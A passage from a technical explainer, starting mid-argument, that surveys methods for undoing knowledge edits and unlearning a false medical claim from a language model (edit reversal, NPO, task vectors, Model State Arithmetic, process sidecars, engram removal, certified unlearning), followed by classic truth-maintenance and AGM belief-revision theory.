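Deleting the largest piece removes the original 2 along with the edit's 8. The method can remove the new answer by deleting enough, but it recovers the old one only if the right remainder is left, and no step in the procedure ensures that. For example, GPT-2 XL originally placed one highway in Georgia. An edit changed its answer to Venezuela, and after the attempted reversal it answered Mexico.

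Other pieces and other layers probably also carry the old answer, since it returns so often. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) recovered the old answer for about 80% of edited facts by adding a learned prompt, without changing the weights.

AlphaEdit's edits are much harder to reverse, because they lie in rarely used directions and don't stand out among the largest pieces. In the example above, this is like adding 0.5 to the smaller number, so deleting the largest pieces first would remove the useful 2 before the edit. On GPT-2 XL the best reversal rate was 81%, after deleting 475 of the 1,600 pieces in each edited matrix. On Llama 3 it was only 64%, after deleting 2,162 of 4,096.

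The best number of pieces also varies greatly, and the researchers found it by comparing the model's answers with the original ones. A defender without the original model can't make that comparison and would have to guess when to stop.

An appendix extends the test to 1,000 facts written in ten successive batches of 100. After MEMIT, the best reversal rates were 81% on GPT-2 XL, 59% on GPT-J and 49% on Qwen2.5. After AlphaEdit, they were 81% on GPT-2 XL and 62% on Llama 3. These rates are close to those for 1,000 facts written all at once.

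A defender who can make practice edits can also use them to train a mask, a grid of zeros and ones that switches off selected weights. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) describes training a single mask on 3,000 edits and testing it on 1,700 others. In the comparison by Baser and colleagues, this approach recovered the original answer for about 73% of new facts. That one mask works so well strongly suggests that different edits leave similar patterns in the weights.

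Deleting the largest pieces reverses every edit in the matrix, including the ones worth keeping. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* by writing 100 facts into GPT-2 XL with ROME and then deleting the largest pieces. Afterward, the model's answers on the facts they wanted to keep matched the edited model's only 21% of the time.

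They propose a more selective method for when the bad edits are already known. It gives each entry in the largest singular vectors a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the entry. Training adjusts the gates until the model responds to the bad facts as it would without the largest pieces, while a penalty discourages changes at words other than the subject. When they reversed 50 of the 100 facts this way, the model returned to its original answer for 96% of them and kept the edited answer for 74% of the others.

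The simpler method, editing the bad facts back with AlphaEdit, scored 85% on both counts. On a second set of facts, the gates preserved 77% of the other edits, compared with 47% for editing back. But when the researchers reversed only one fact at a time on Llama 3, in a test with an editor called SimIE, the gates preserved 92.7% of the other edits and editing back preserved 98.9%. The gate results show that edits can be partly separable within the same pieces of a matrix, but gates are not clearly better than editing back.

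All these methods rely on strong, computed edits, so they are of little use to the hospital. There is no reason to expect a claim its model learned through ordinary training to be in the largest pieces of the model's matrices.

### Training against the unwanted pages

If the engineers still have the false pages but no older weights, they can try to train the claim away. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which is ordinary training with the sign reversed:

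$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Each step now makes the text of the false pages less probable. The process has no natural end, because the loss on a word is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the word's probability, and this rises without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The steps also tend to grow as the claim weakens, because the factor $1 - p$ in the gradient rises about a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.99, as the probability of "safe" falls from 0.99 to 0.01. The largest steps therefore tend to come when the claim has almost gone, and they change weights that the model uses for everything else.

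Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) warn in *Unmerge* that one extra pass through the data can take a model from forgetting too little to collapsing. A common precaution, called GradDiff, is to train the model normally on material worth keeping at the same time. This helps, but someone has to choose how much weight to give forgetting and how much to give retention.

Negative Preference Optimization, or NPO, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes the push fade. It compares the current probability of an unwanted text with the probability before unlearning began. If $r$ is the first divided by the second, NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent step by

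$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the start $r = 1$ and the factor is 1, so NPO begins as plain gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, the factor falls to 0.18 when the text has become a tenth as probable and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable. A smaller $\beta$ makes the factor fall more slowly. The falling factor makes a collapse much less likely, but like gradient ascent, NPO only makes the unwanted text less probable. It uses no information about what the model would have answered if it had never read the page.

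Task vectors, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022, use subtraction instead. A task vector is the weight difference that results from training on one task. To unlearn some data, engineers first train the finished model on that data until it overfits and then subtract the resulting difference, as *SEPS* (2025) and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) both describe:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{overfit}} - \theta)$$

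The number $\alpha$ sets how much to subtract. Training the model further on the data it should forget serves only to measure the direction in which those data move the weights.

Computing a task vector by training the finished model further on the unwanted data is a problem because the model has already learned that data. If a linear memory already returns the taught value for a key, further training on that pair changes nothing, leaving no task vector to subtract. A real network always has some loss left to reduce, so further training will change its weights, but much of that change may come from memorising the exact wording of the pages. Rezaei and colleagues similarly suspect that such a vector mixes the effect of the unwanted data with what the model already knows.

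Tang and colleagues try to calculate the unwanted part of a weight difference without further training. Their method, Unmerge, starts with the total weight difference from a training run. In each layer, it finds the few directions that the unwanted data use most and the few that the remaining data use most. It then solves for a correction that cancels the training's effect along the first set while disturbing the second as little as possible. Unmerge works well for removing a whole class of pictures from an image classifier, but the researchers found that a random selection of individual records has no directions of its own to remove. The aspirin pages are probably closer to that case, because they share nearly all their vocabulary with accurate pages about aspirin. Unmerge calculates a separability score before it changes any weights, so the engineers would be warned of this problem.

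### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Task vectors measure the effect of the unwanted data on a model that has already learned it. Model State Arithmetic, or MSA, measures it on an earlier checkpoint instead. Rezaei and colleagues presented the method at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. For the hospital, the engineers would load checkpoint two, train it only on the false pages $C$, and subtract the resulting difference from the current model:

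$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{10} - \alpha\,\big(T(\theta_2, C) - \theta_2\big)$$

As before, $T(\theta_2, C)$ is the weights after training checkpoint two on $C$. In the linear memory, the difference between these weights and checkpoint two captures the whole change from the old value to the false one, because checkpoint two doesn't yet return the false value. The engineers can also train checkpoint two on a small sample of material worth keeping and add the resulting change in weights back. The amount of computation depends on the number of unwanted pages, not the size of the training set, so this takes far less computation than running eight updates again.

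The researchers tested MSA on three benchmarks. In TOFU, a model learns about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them, 20 in the main test. A GPT-4o judge compared each answer with the true one, with the answer from a model retrained without those authors, and with several wrong ones. These are the percentages for OLMo-2-7B, a model whose developers publish its intermediate checkpoints:

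| Method | True answer forgotten | Matches retrained model | Other authors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 19 | 14 | 94 |
| GradDiff | 45 | 23 | 83 |
| Task vector | 53 | 26 | 82 |
| NPO | 71 | 30 | 76 |
| RMU | 92 | 8 | 94 |
| MSA | 84 | 42 | 82 |
| Retrained model | 99 | 99 | 100 |

RMU disrupts the internal vectors that the model computes for unwanted text. It does much better than the other methods at stopping the model from giving the true answer while keeping everything else. But it often makes the model refuse to answer, which the retrained model doesn't do, so it matches that model only 8% of the time. MSA has by far the highest score for matching the retrained model, the column that comes closest to measuring retrain equivalence.

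Even so, MSA matched the retrained model on fewer than half of the questions. The University of Maryland's announcement, *UMD Team Develops Precise ‘Undo Button’ for AI Memory*, calls it a "surgically precise rollback tool", which seems inconsistent with that figure. But the comparison is a little unfair to MSA. The authors are invented, so the retrained model's answers about them are guesses, and a second retrained model might well give different ones.

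RESTOR is closer to the hospital's problem because it teaches a model false information about real, well-known people and things. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights correctly answered 64.8% of 1,051 questions about them before this training and 44.3% afterwards. MSA raised the score to 64.0%, and NPO raised it to 48.5%. The task vector left it almost unchanged at 44.5%, and GradDiff lowered it to 26.1%.

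The 64.0% came from a relatively easy test, because the false documents were all that the model had learned since the checkpoint from which MSA measured their effect. Repeating that training and subtracting the difference is close to restoring the checkpoint, which anyone who has the checkpoint could do directly. In a harder test, MSA started from the version of Llama before its training as an assistant, so it had to remove the false documents while keeping the assistant training. It scored 59.4%, still well ahead of the other methods.

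In MUSE-Books, a model learns 29 books and then has to forget four of them. One way to check whether it has is a membership test, which uses the model's probabilities to predict whether a text was in its training data. A score of 1 means the test is always right, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. For OLMo, the score was 1.00 before unlearning and 0.45 for a model that had never seen the four books. MSA lowered the score to 0.37 and kept nearly all of the model's knowledge of the other books. After NPO, the score was still 1.00, although the model had largely stopped reproducing the text.

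The checkpoint doesn't have to come from immediately before the update, but a much older one works less well. OLMo had trained on about 4 trillion tokens before it learned the TOFU authors. Checkpoints from 3.7 and 3.9 trillion tokens worked as well as the one from immediately before, with 44% and 45% of answers matching the retrained model. With a checkpoint from 500 billion tokens, the match fell to 31%, and the share of other authors kept fell from 82% to 64%. The checkpoint's age mattered less on RESTOR, where accuracy fell only from 47.8% to 45.7% over the same range. The researchers think this is because false information has a more distinctive effect on the weights.

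In MUSE-Books, the oldest checkpoints removed too much. Membership scores fell to 0.14 and 0.04, far below those of a model never trained on the books, so the test could again identify the books, this time because they were unusually unfamiliar to the model. The checkpoint must also predate the model's first training on the unwanted data. When a model was trained on the TOFU authors twice, with ordinary web text in between, checkpoints from after the first round gave worse results than earlier ones.

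The researchers also ran NPO, GradDiff and other methods on earlier checkpoints and transferred the resulting weight changes to the final model. This usually damaged the rest of its knowledge more than running those methods on it directly. MSA's advantage therefore seems to come from measuring what the unwanted data taught the model, and not just from having older weights.

This makes MSA the most promising option for the hospital among the methods that need little compute, provided that its engineers know which pages are false and still have checkpoint two. The hard part is choosing $\alpha$. In the TOFU experiments, the researchers tried several values and picked one using a score that included agreement with the retrained model. The hospital has no retrained model, so its engineers would have to set $\alpha$ by asking their model about aspirin and a sample of other medicines. If $\alpha$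 is too small, part of the claim remains, but if it is too large, the model may overshoot its old answer and warn against aspirin even for the heart patients who need it.

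## Undoing a claim after the model has gone on learning

Subtracting a saved weight difference restores the old weights only if nothing has changed since. The hospital's engineers have run seven updates since month three, and the two-weight memory shows what goes wrong in that case. Claim 1 added $(1, 0)$ to the weights, and claim 2 then moved them to $(0.64, -0.48)$. Suppose claim 1 turns out to be false and an engineer subtracts its original update:

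$$(0.64, -0.48) - (1, 0) = (-0.36, -0.48)$$

Claim 2's key now returns $-0.6$ instead of the correct 0, so the subtraction has broken a sound claim. It also hasn't restored claim 1's key, which returned 0 before the model learned that claim and now returns $-0.36$.

The counterfactual model is $(0, 0)$, because without claim 1, claim 2's key would already have returned 0 and teaching claim 2 would have changed nothing. Subtracting a smaller multiple $c$ of the original update leaves $(0.64 - c, -0.48)$. The second weight is $-0.48$ for every $c$, so the result is always at least 0.48 away from the counterfactual model. At the closest point, $c = 0.64$, claim 1's key returns 0 again but claim 2's key returns $-0.384$.

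The $-0.48$ came from claim 2's update, which compensated for a side effect of claim 1. Once claim 1 goes, the compensation has to go too. Teaching claim 2 removed whatever part of the weights pointed along its key, and this changed what was left of claim 1's update:

$$(1, 0) - 0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48)$$

Subtracting this transformed update from the current weights gives exactly $(0, 0)$.

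### Carrying an update through later training

The same reasoning works for a real network, approximately. Let $\theta$ be the weights that the model would have had without the claim, and $u$ the change that the claim made to them. Let $F$ stand for all the later training, so that $F(\theta)$ is the weights it produces when it starts from $\theta$. The current model is $F(\theta + u)$, and the counterfactual model is $F(\theta)$. If $u$ is small,

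$$F(\theta + u) = F(\theta) + Ju + O(\lVert u \rVert^2)$$

The matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of $F$, which measure how a small change in the starting weights changes the final ones. The last term is an error that shrinks with the square of the size of $u$. So, to a first approximation, the current model contains $Ju$ rather than $u$.

Under plain gradient descent, each training step turns a small difference $d$ between two models into $(I - \eta H)d$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $H$ is the curvature matrix of the loss on the new material. $J$ is the product of the factors $(I - \eta H)$ over all the later steps. The claim's trace stays the same in directions that the later material doesn't constrain, and usually shrinks in directions that it constrains strongly. Because this shrinkage is uneven, the trace also changes direction.

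Sweeney (2026), in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, proved how much this matters for subtraction. Let $r_\perp$ be the part of $Ju$ at right angles to $u$. Then for every multiple $c$,

$$\lVert F(\theta + u) - c\,u - F(\theta) \rVert \;\ge\; \lVert r_\perp \rVert - \tfrac{L}{2}\lVert u \rVert^2$$

where $L$ limits how fast $J$ itself can change. Subtracting $Ju$ instead leaves an error of at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\lVert u \rVert^2$. In the two-weight memory $L$ is 0 and $r_\perp$ is $(0, -0.48)$, so the theorem gives exactly the 0.48 found above. It also covers AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of recent gradients, provided that the later training is smooth and that its data, their order and all random choices stay fixed.

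Tuning $c$ cannot remove this error. The same limit applies to other methods that subtract a multiple of a fixed vector, including Model State Arithmetic, unless the vector points along $Ju$.

Nobody can write out $J$ for a language model, but $Ju$ is a single vector, and Sweeney estimates it by rerunning the later training once from $\theta - u$:

$$Ju \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(\theta + u) - F(\theta - u)\big]$$

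The current model already supplies $F(\theta + u)$. The edit uses this estimate of $Ju$ to subtract $c\,u + g\,(Ju - u)$. Sweeney calls the second term a process sidecar. A fixed rule selects $c$ and $g$ from 24 combinations based on tests of the edited models, without using the counterfactual model.

In the experiments, language models first learned a general skill, then 64 secret codes made of random characters, and finally to refuse requests connected with those codes. The edits were meant to remove the codes and keep the refusals. Sweeney measured how strongly each edited model preferred refusing to complying, on a scale where 0 matches the unedited model and 1 matches the counterfactual. The sidecar edit scored higher than plain subtraction in all 60 trials, 20 on each of three models, by an average of 0.37. Both edits left the codes almost impossible to pick out from decoys. When the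 experiment was repeated with new data, the sidecar edit again scored higher in all 70 trials, ten of them on a model with 8 billion weights. Gradient ascent also removed the codes, but its refusal scores ranged from $-15$ to $-55$ across the settings tried on two of the models.

These results support the method more strongly than the theory behind it. The first-order theory implies that $c$ and $g$ should both be 1. When Sweeney required $c$ and $g$ to be equal and tried 24 values, the edit did worse than the unrestricted one in all 60 trials, by about 0.25 on average. So roughly two thirds of the advantage over plain subtraction came from letting the coefficients differ. On the model with 1.5 billion weights, the rule always chose a $g$ of either $-0.5$ or 2.0, the two ends of the range. Sweeney attributes this to second-order effects, which the theory allows for. But the rule also favours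 whichever acceptable edit makes the model refuse most firmly, which could lead to an extreme $g$ without bringing the model closer to the counterfactual in other respects.

A more basic problem is that rerunning the later training from $\theta - u$ takes as long as rerunning it from $\theta$, and the run from $\theta$ would produce the counterfactual model itself. Sweeney's reason for editing is to keep features of the deployed model that a retrained one might lack, such as those that depend on the order of its data. That reason is weak here because the extra run repeats the same later training anyway.

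The experiments also differ considerably from the hospital's problem. Most of the models had at most 1.5 billion weights, and the main runs changed only low-rank adapters. Unlike a claim about aspirin, a random code has few connections to anything else a model learns, and the models went through only one more stage of training after learning it. The theorem is more useful to the hospital than the method, because it explains why a weight difference saved in month three is the wrong one to subtract in month ten.

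### The same material in a different order

Suppose the two-weight memory had learned claim 2 first. Claim 2's key already returned 0, so the weights would have stayed at $(0, 0)$, and claim 1 would then have moved them to $(1, 0)$. Without claim 1, the weights would again end at $(0, 0)$, and this time subtracting the original update gives exactly that result. The right correction for claim 1 therefore depends on what the memory learned after it.

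This is a serious problem for local unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the material to be forgotten. The gradient for claim 1 always points along its key, $(1, 0)$, so a local method can change only the first weight. It can reach the target from $(1, 0)$ but not from $(0.64, -0.48)$, however many steps it takes.

Yu and colleagues, whose definition of retrain equivalence averages differences between predictions, proved a related result for linear models with more weights than training examples. They train one model on dataset A and then B, and another on B and then A. Each stage penalises moving far from the previous weights. Gradient ascent then runs on both models with the same unwanted examples. If $d_0$ is the difference between their weights at the start, the difference after $t$ steps is

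$$d_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{n}X^{\top}X\right)^{t} d_0$$

The $n$ rows of $X$ are the inputs of the unwanted examples. Every step enlarges the part of the difference along those inputs, so the two models' predictions move apart exponentially. Once the distance between them exceeds $4\varepsilon$, at least one of the two models must be further than $\varepsilon$ from any given retrained model.

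The two-weight memory shows why they differ. Gradient ascent moves the output away from the taught value in proportion to the current error. With $\eta = 0.05$, each step multiplies the error by 1.1. At $(1, 0)$ the memory returns the taught value for claim 1, so the error is zero and the weights never move. At $(0.64, -0.48)$ the error is $-0.36$, and the first weight passes 0 at step eleven and keeps falling.

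The theorem has a gap because it compares both models with the same retrained model. If the two models also saw the remaining data in different orders, each could have a different retrained model as its correct target. The two models could then move apart while each approached its own target.

Yu and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their language model experiments. They trained five base models, with 1 billion to 14 billion weights, in four stages: following instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, and the other three stayed in the same order. Without the refusal stage, the sequence is always the same, so all four versions of a model have the same counterfactual.

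The researchers then unlearned the refusals with three local methods: gradient ascent, Negative Preference Optimization and its simplified version, SimNPO. The table shows how much gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a standard refusal and 20 rewordings, so a larger number means more forgetting.

| Position of refusal stage | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
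|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 14.9 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| Second | 5.3 | 7.2 | 0.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Third | 6.3 | 8.2 | 0.6 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Last | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.9 |

Unlearning used a smaller step size for the two largest models, so their numbers aren't comparable with the others. Within each column, only the order of training differs, and it changes the result severalfold. The order also changed the side effects of unlearning, and for the larger models the effect on accuracy in a mathematics test varied by more than 20 percentage points.

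Models were slowest to forget what they had just learned. The version with the refusal stage last forgot least in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. This may be partly because, as in the two-weight example, a freshly learned claim has almost no error left, so gradient ascent starts with a small gradient. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yu and colleagues also found versions of the Llama models that started with nearly identical predictions but diverged during unlearning.

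If the pattern holds for facts, the aspirin claim would be easier to suppress in the hospital's model in month ten than in month three. Undoing it could still be hard, because other weights may have changed to compensate for it over the seven updates, and a local method could leave those changes in place.

Training order can also determine whether unlearning suppresses an answer in more than one wording or only in the wording it targets. In a smaller experiment, a Llama model with 3 billion weights learned two differently worded compliant answers and one refusal for each of 40 unsafe requests. The researchers then ran gradient ascent on one of the compliant wordings. In four of the six training orders, only that wording became less likely. In the other two, both compliant wordings became less likely than the refusal. The hospital could get either result by running the same procedure on the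 sentence "aspirin is safe for all children", because the result depends on training order, which is not an input to the procedure.

Even the order of the unwanted examples within one unlearning run matters. Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni (2026), in *Controlling Path Dependence in Gradient Ascent Unlearning through Forget-Set Ordering*, tested image and text classifiers and found that starting with the examples the model was most certain about preserved its other abilities better than a random order did.

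This doesn't rule out retrain equivalence in general, because Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use the retained data, methods that prepare for unlearning during training, and certified methods with more access to the model or data. According to them, a method can't guarantee retrain equivalence if it uses only the unwanted material and ignores the training history. An engineer who has only a downloaded model and a list of false pages is limited to such methods. The hospital's engineers kept checkpoints and an update log, so they can use a method that takes the history into account.

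### Removing several claims

The hospital will probably find more than one false claim. Ideally, withdrawing the aspirin claim in November and a claim about antibiotics in December would have the same result as withdrawing them in the opposite order.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, propose a method with this property. The name comes from neuroscience, where an engram is the physical trace of a memory. For each matrix $W$ in a network, they compute the part that responds to a chosen concept:

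$$W^{+} = W\,\Sigma_{+}\,(\Sigma_{+} + \Sigma_{-})^{\dagger}$$

Here $\Sigma_{+}$ summarises how strongly inputs about the concept use each direction, $\Sigma_{-}$ does the same for all other inputs, and $\dagger$ denotes a generalised inverse. If only inputs about the concept use a direction, $W^{+}$ contains everything $W$ does in that direction, and if other inputs use it just as strongly, $W^{+}$ contains half. To remove the concept, the method subtracts $\alpha W^{+}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the removal.

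The calculation needs one pass through the data and no gradients. On the TOFU benchmark of invented authors, the method used about a thirtieth of the computation of gradient-based unlearning and removed exact wording more thoroughly than the eight other methods tested. It scored 0.82 overall, below Negative Preference Optimization's 0.94, mainly because membership tests could still detect the forgotten data.

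In these experiments, Kwon and colleagues filter the whole matrix because they assume that the random weights before training contributed almost nothing. The formula therefore doesn't isolate what a single update taught. For the hospital, subtracting an aspirin engram would remove much of what the model computes from text about aspirin, including sound knowledge from before update three.

Engineers can remove several engrams in any order if they compute all of them from the same model. Removing two means calculating $W - \alpha W_1^{+} - \alpha W_2^{+}$, and the order of subtraction doesn't affect the result. In an appendix, *AI Engram* makes the stronger proposal that memories combine into "a consistent equilibrium regardless of the learning sequence."

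Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, tested what happens when removal requests arrive one at a time, so that each engram comes from the model as the previous removal left it. Removing concept 1 and then concept 2 in this way multiplies the matrix by two filters, $(I - \alpha P_1)(I - \alpha P_2)$, where $P_i$ is the factor that turns $W$ into the engram of concept $i$. Matrix products generally depend on order. Even if the filters themselves stayed fixed, swapping them would change the product by

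$$\alpha^2\,(P_1 P_2 - P_2 P_1)$$

In a deep network the filters change as well, because an edit to one layer alters the inputs to the next.

Schessl ran the published code on three language models with 0.5 to 1.1 billion weights, using six facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower and the organ that makes insulin. Schessl removed three facts in two ways, either computing fresh engrams for each removal or computing all the engrams at the start. The resulting weights differed by 61% to 71% of the size of the whole edit. Swapping the order in which the facts about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre were removed gave a difference of 81% to 100% of the edit's size. The difference was 47% to 68% for the facts about the Eiffel Tower and the programming language Python, which have less in common.

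The order of removal also affected facts that nobody had tried to remove. In one model, the correct tokens for the Colosseum's location had an average probability of about 43% when the facts about the two Paris landmarks were removed in one order, and 0.15% when they were removed in the other.

Removed facts also partly came back. In the smallest model, the corresponding probability for the Eiffel Tower was about 95% before that fact was removed, 0.01% just after, and 0.8% once two unrelated facts had also been removed. The last figure is about sixty times higher than the one before it, though still far too low for the model to give the right answer normally. So a test the hospital ran in November would not be enough to show that the aspirin claim was still gone after another removal in December.

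This is good evidence against assuming that successive removals commute, but not against the arithmetic for engrams computed together. The test used one set of facts and one strength, $\alpha = 0.6$, which Kwon and colleagues had chosen for a different model. In the smallest model, that strength produced a relative change more than twice as large as in the other two and badly damaged unrelated facts. The $\alpha^2$ in the formula suggests that weaker edits would depend less on order. Schessl also varied the order of removal, while the hypothesis in *AI Engram* concerns the order of learning. The order of learning clearly mattered in the experiments by Yu and colleagues, which bear more directly on that hypothesis.

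### Removal with a guarantee

A method that records enough during training can correct for both later learning and earlier removals. *A Unified Gradient-based Framework for Task-agnostic Continual Learning-Unlearning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combines continual learning and unlearning by keeping a small sample of old material and pushing the model's outputs towards those of an ideal retrained model, but it doesn't guarantee how close they get. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (Hu, Duan and Zhang, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) provides a guarantee for one simple kind of continual learning.

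In their setting, a model learns a series of tasks, which correspond to the hospital's updates. For task $t$, training finds the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\text{average loss on task } t \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w_{t-1} \rVert^2$$

The second term penalizes forgetting, with strength $\lambda$. If two models start task $t$ with a small difference $d$, training changes the difference to approximately $\lambda(H_t + \lambda I)^{-1}d$, where $H_t$ is the curvature of the loss on the task. The difference stays the same in directions with no curvature. Where the curvature equals $\lambda$, the difference halves with each task, so less than 1% of it is left after seven such tasks.

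To remove task $s$, the engineers can therefore carry its saved weight difference through every later task and subtract the result:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_t - \left[\prod_{i=s+1}^{t} \lambda\,(H_i + \lambda I)^{-1}\right](w_s - w_{s-1})$$

This is the same subtraction that worked for the two keys, but it uses stored curvature instead of Sweeney's rerun. If the engineers have already removed other tasks, further terms correct for the effect of those removals.

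The result only approximates the retrained model, so the method adds random noise to hide the remaining difference. A removal is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-certified if, for every set $O$ of possible weights,

$$\Pr(\text{edited model in } O) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(\text{retrained model in } O) + \delta$$

and the same holds with the two models swapped. Both models include the noise. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a tiny $\delta$, no result can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. The amount of noise is proportional to a proven upper limit on the distance between the edited and retrained weights, so a more accurate correction needs less noise.

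The researchers also analysed a method that makes no correction. It relies on later training to reduce the old task's influence and adds enough noise to mask what remains. It requires no storage but works poorly for recent tasks. The proof shows the remaining influence shrinking with each later task only if the loss curves upwards in every direction near the weights. Neural networks often violate this condition, and the proven limit on the remaining influence can then grow with every task.

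They compared the methods on 30 successive image-classification tasks, with a pretrained network in which only the last three layers could change:

| Method | Distance from retrained weights | Time (seconds) | Peak memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0 | 951 | 932 |
| Detailed stored curvature | 0.0087 | 269 | 5,679 |
| Diagonal stored curvature | 0.0094 | 284 | 1,130 |
| Diagonal, older records deleted | 0.0451 | 278 | 1,114 |
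| No correction | 0.0835 | 261 | 974 |

The diagonal version stores one curvature value per weight and is nearly as accurate as the detailed one. With noise added, the versions that store curvature had accuracy close to that of a retrained model. In a separate comparison, the proven limit was about six times the actual distance for these methods, so they added more noise than needed.

The order of requests also affected accuracy here. Removals were most accurate when each request concerned only tasks learned since the previous request. When requests reached further back, the final error with detailed curvature was about twice as large, even though the same tasks had been removed by the end. Unlike Schessl's sequences, these included terms that correct for earlier removals, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

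A larger $\lambda$ protects what the hospital's model learned about dosing in month one, but it preserves the trace of the aspirin claim in the same way. The value of $\lambda$ that works best for learning may therefore make claims harder to remove.

The hospital could probably store the data this method needs. For a model with 8 billion weights, saving a weight difference and a diagonal curvature at two bytes per number takes 32 gigabytes per update, or 320 gigabytes for all ten. The method's assumptions and limited testing are bigger obstacles. The theory requires training to reach a minimum of the penalised loss, and the test changed only about 420,000 weights. The method also removes whole tasks, but the hospital would need to remove individual examples to keep the sound part of update three. Hu and colleagues say the method extends readily to individual examples.

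The basic certificate covers only the noisy copy that the engineers release. They continue training from an internal copy without the noise, and that copy may still contain traces of the removed data. Hu and colleagues also give a version of the certificate that covers the internal copy. The certificate does not guarantee that the claim itself is gone, because the retrained model could also have learned it from a later update.

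## What happens to conclusions that rested on a withdrawn claim

Suppose the engineers remove the aspirin claim from the hospital's model. The model may already have drawn other conclusions from it, for example that aspirin belongs in a fever plan for an eight-year-old with flu. Those conclusions should be removed too, unless there is some other good reason to believe them. Computer scientists and philosophers worked on this problem long before language models existed, mostly for systems that store each belief as a separate item. Their work shows what information is needed to withdraw a claim cleanly, and it isn't obvious that a neural network has that information.

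### A program that records its reasons

In the late 1970s Jon Doyle of MIT built a truth maintenance system. It runs alongside a problem-solving program and records what that program has deduced from what. *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978) points out that these deductions would otherwise be scattered through the program's text and execution. The full system followed in 1979, and *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) describes it in simplified form.

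The system records each inference as a reason $(I, O, c)$, where $I$ and $O$ are lists of beliefs and $c$ is the conclusion. It must hold $c$ if it holds every belief in $I$ and none in $O$. If both lists are empty, $c$ is a premise. The system may hold a belief only if a non-circular chain of reasons supports it.

If the hospital kept its medical knowledge in such a system, the entries on aspirin might look like this:

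| Belief | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| A trial found no harm in children who took aspirin | Premise, from a trial report |
| Aspirin is safe for all children | The trial found no harm |
| Aspirin suits an eight-year-old with flu | Aspirin is safe for all children |
| The pharmacy should stock aspirin | Aspirin suits an eight-year-old with flu |
| Heart patients take aspirin daily | Premise, from ward records |
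| The pharmacy should stock aspirin | Heart patients take aspirin daily |

Now the trial report turns out to be wrong, and someone deletes the premise in the first row. Nobody needs to have worked out in advance which conclusions depended on the report. The system drops the belief that aspirin is safe for all children, because its only reason is gone, and then the belief about the eight-year-old. It keeps the belief that the pharmacy should stock aspirin, because the reason about heart patients still supports it.

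Suppose someone had also recorded that aspirin is safe for all children because it suits an eight-year-old with flu. Without the ban on circular support, those two beliefs could keep supporting each other after the report was withdrawn. A language model trained on its own transcripts has no such protection, since its past recommendations can become evidence for the claim that produced them.

The list $O$ lets a conclusion depend on the absence of something. For example, the safety claim could hold because the trial found no harm and nobody has retracted the report. Adding a retraction notice then removes the safety claim but leaves the report on record.

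All this depends on complete records. The program doesn't understand its entries, so if somebody had entered "acetylsalicylic acid is fine for under-twelves" as a separate premise, that premise would remain after the withdrawal.

### Removing a belief from a logical theory

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson took a more abstract approach, now called AGM after their initials. It gives conditions that a rational change of belief should satisfy, without recording the reasons for each belief. In the usual version, a state of belief is a set $K$ of sentences that contains every sentence its members logically imply.

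Contraction, written $K \div \alpha$, removes the sentence $\alpha$. Expansion, written $K + \alpha$, adds $\alpha$ and all that now follows. Revision adds $\alpha$ after first making room for it by removing its negation:

$$K * \alpha = (K \div \neg\alpha) + \alpha$$

If the hospital contracts its beliefs by "aspirin is safe for all children", it stops believing the sentence but doesn't start believing that the sentence is false. To believe that, it has to revise its beliefs by the sentence's negation.

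A contraction should give up as little as possible, but this rarely determines which beliefs to give up. Someone who believes both $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and has to stop believing "$\alpha$ and $\beta$", could drop either. In AGM, the choice depends on an ordering called epistemic entrenchment, which ranks sentences by how reluctant the believer should be to lose them.

The most disputed of the AGM rules is the recovery postulate. It requires that withdrawing a sentence and then putting it back restores every original belief:

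$$K \subseteq (K \div \alpha) + \alpha$$

The recovery postulate requires that withdrawing a claim and then accepting it again restore every belief lost in the withdrawal, as one might expect of an undo button. Critics object with cases like this one. A pharmacist reads about a trial of a new drug in children, and so believes that there has been a trial of the drug. The report was fabricated, so the pharmacist stops believing that there has been any trial at all. A week later, a reliable colleague mentions a trial of the drug in adults. Under the postulate, the pharmacist must again believe that there was a trial in children, although the only evidence for it was fabricated.

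The problem comes from the sentence "if any trial has tested the drug, one has tested it in children". The original belief implies this sentence, so it was already in $K$, and recovery holds only if the contraction keeps it. But if it is kept, the pharmacist only has to hear of any trial for the false belief to follow again.

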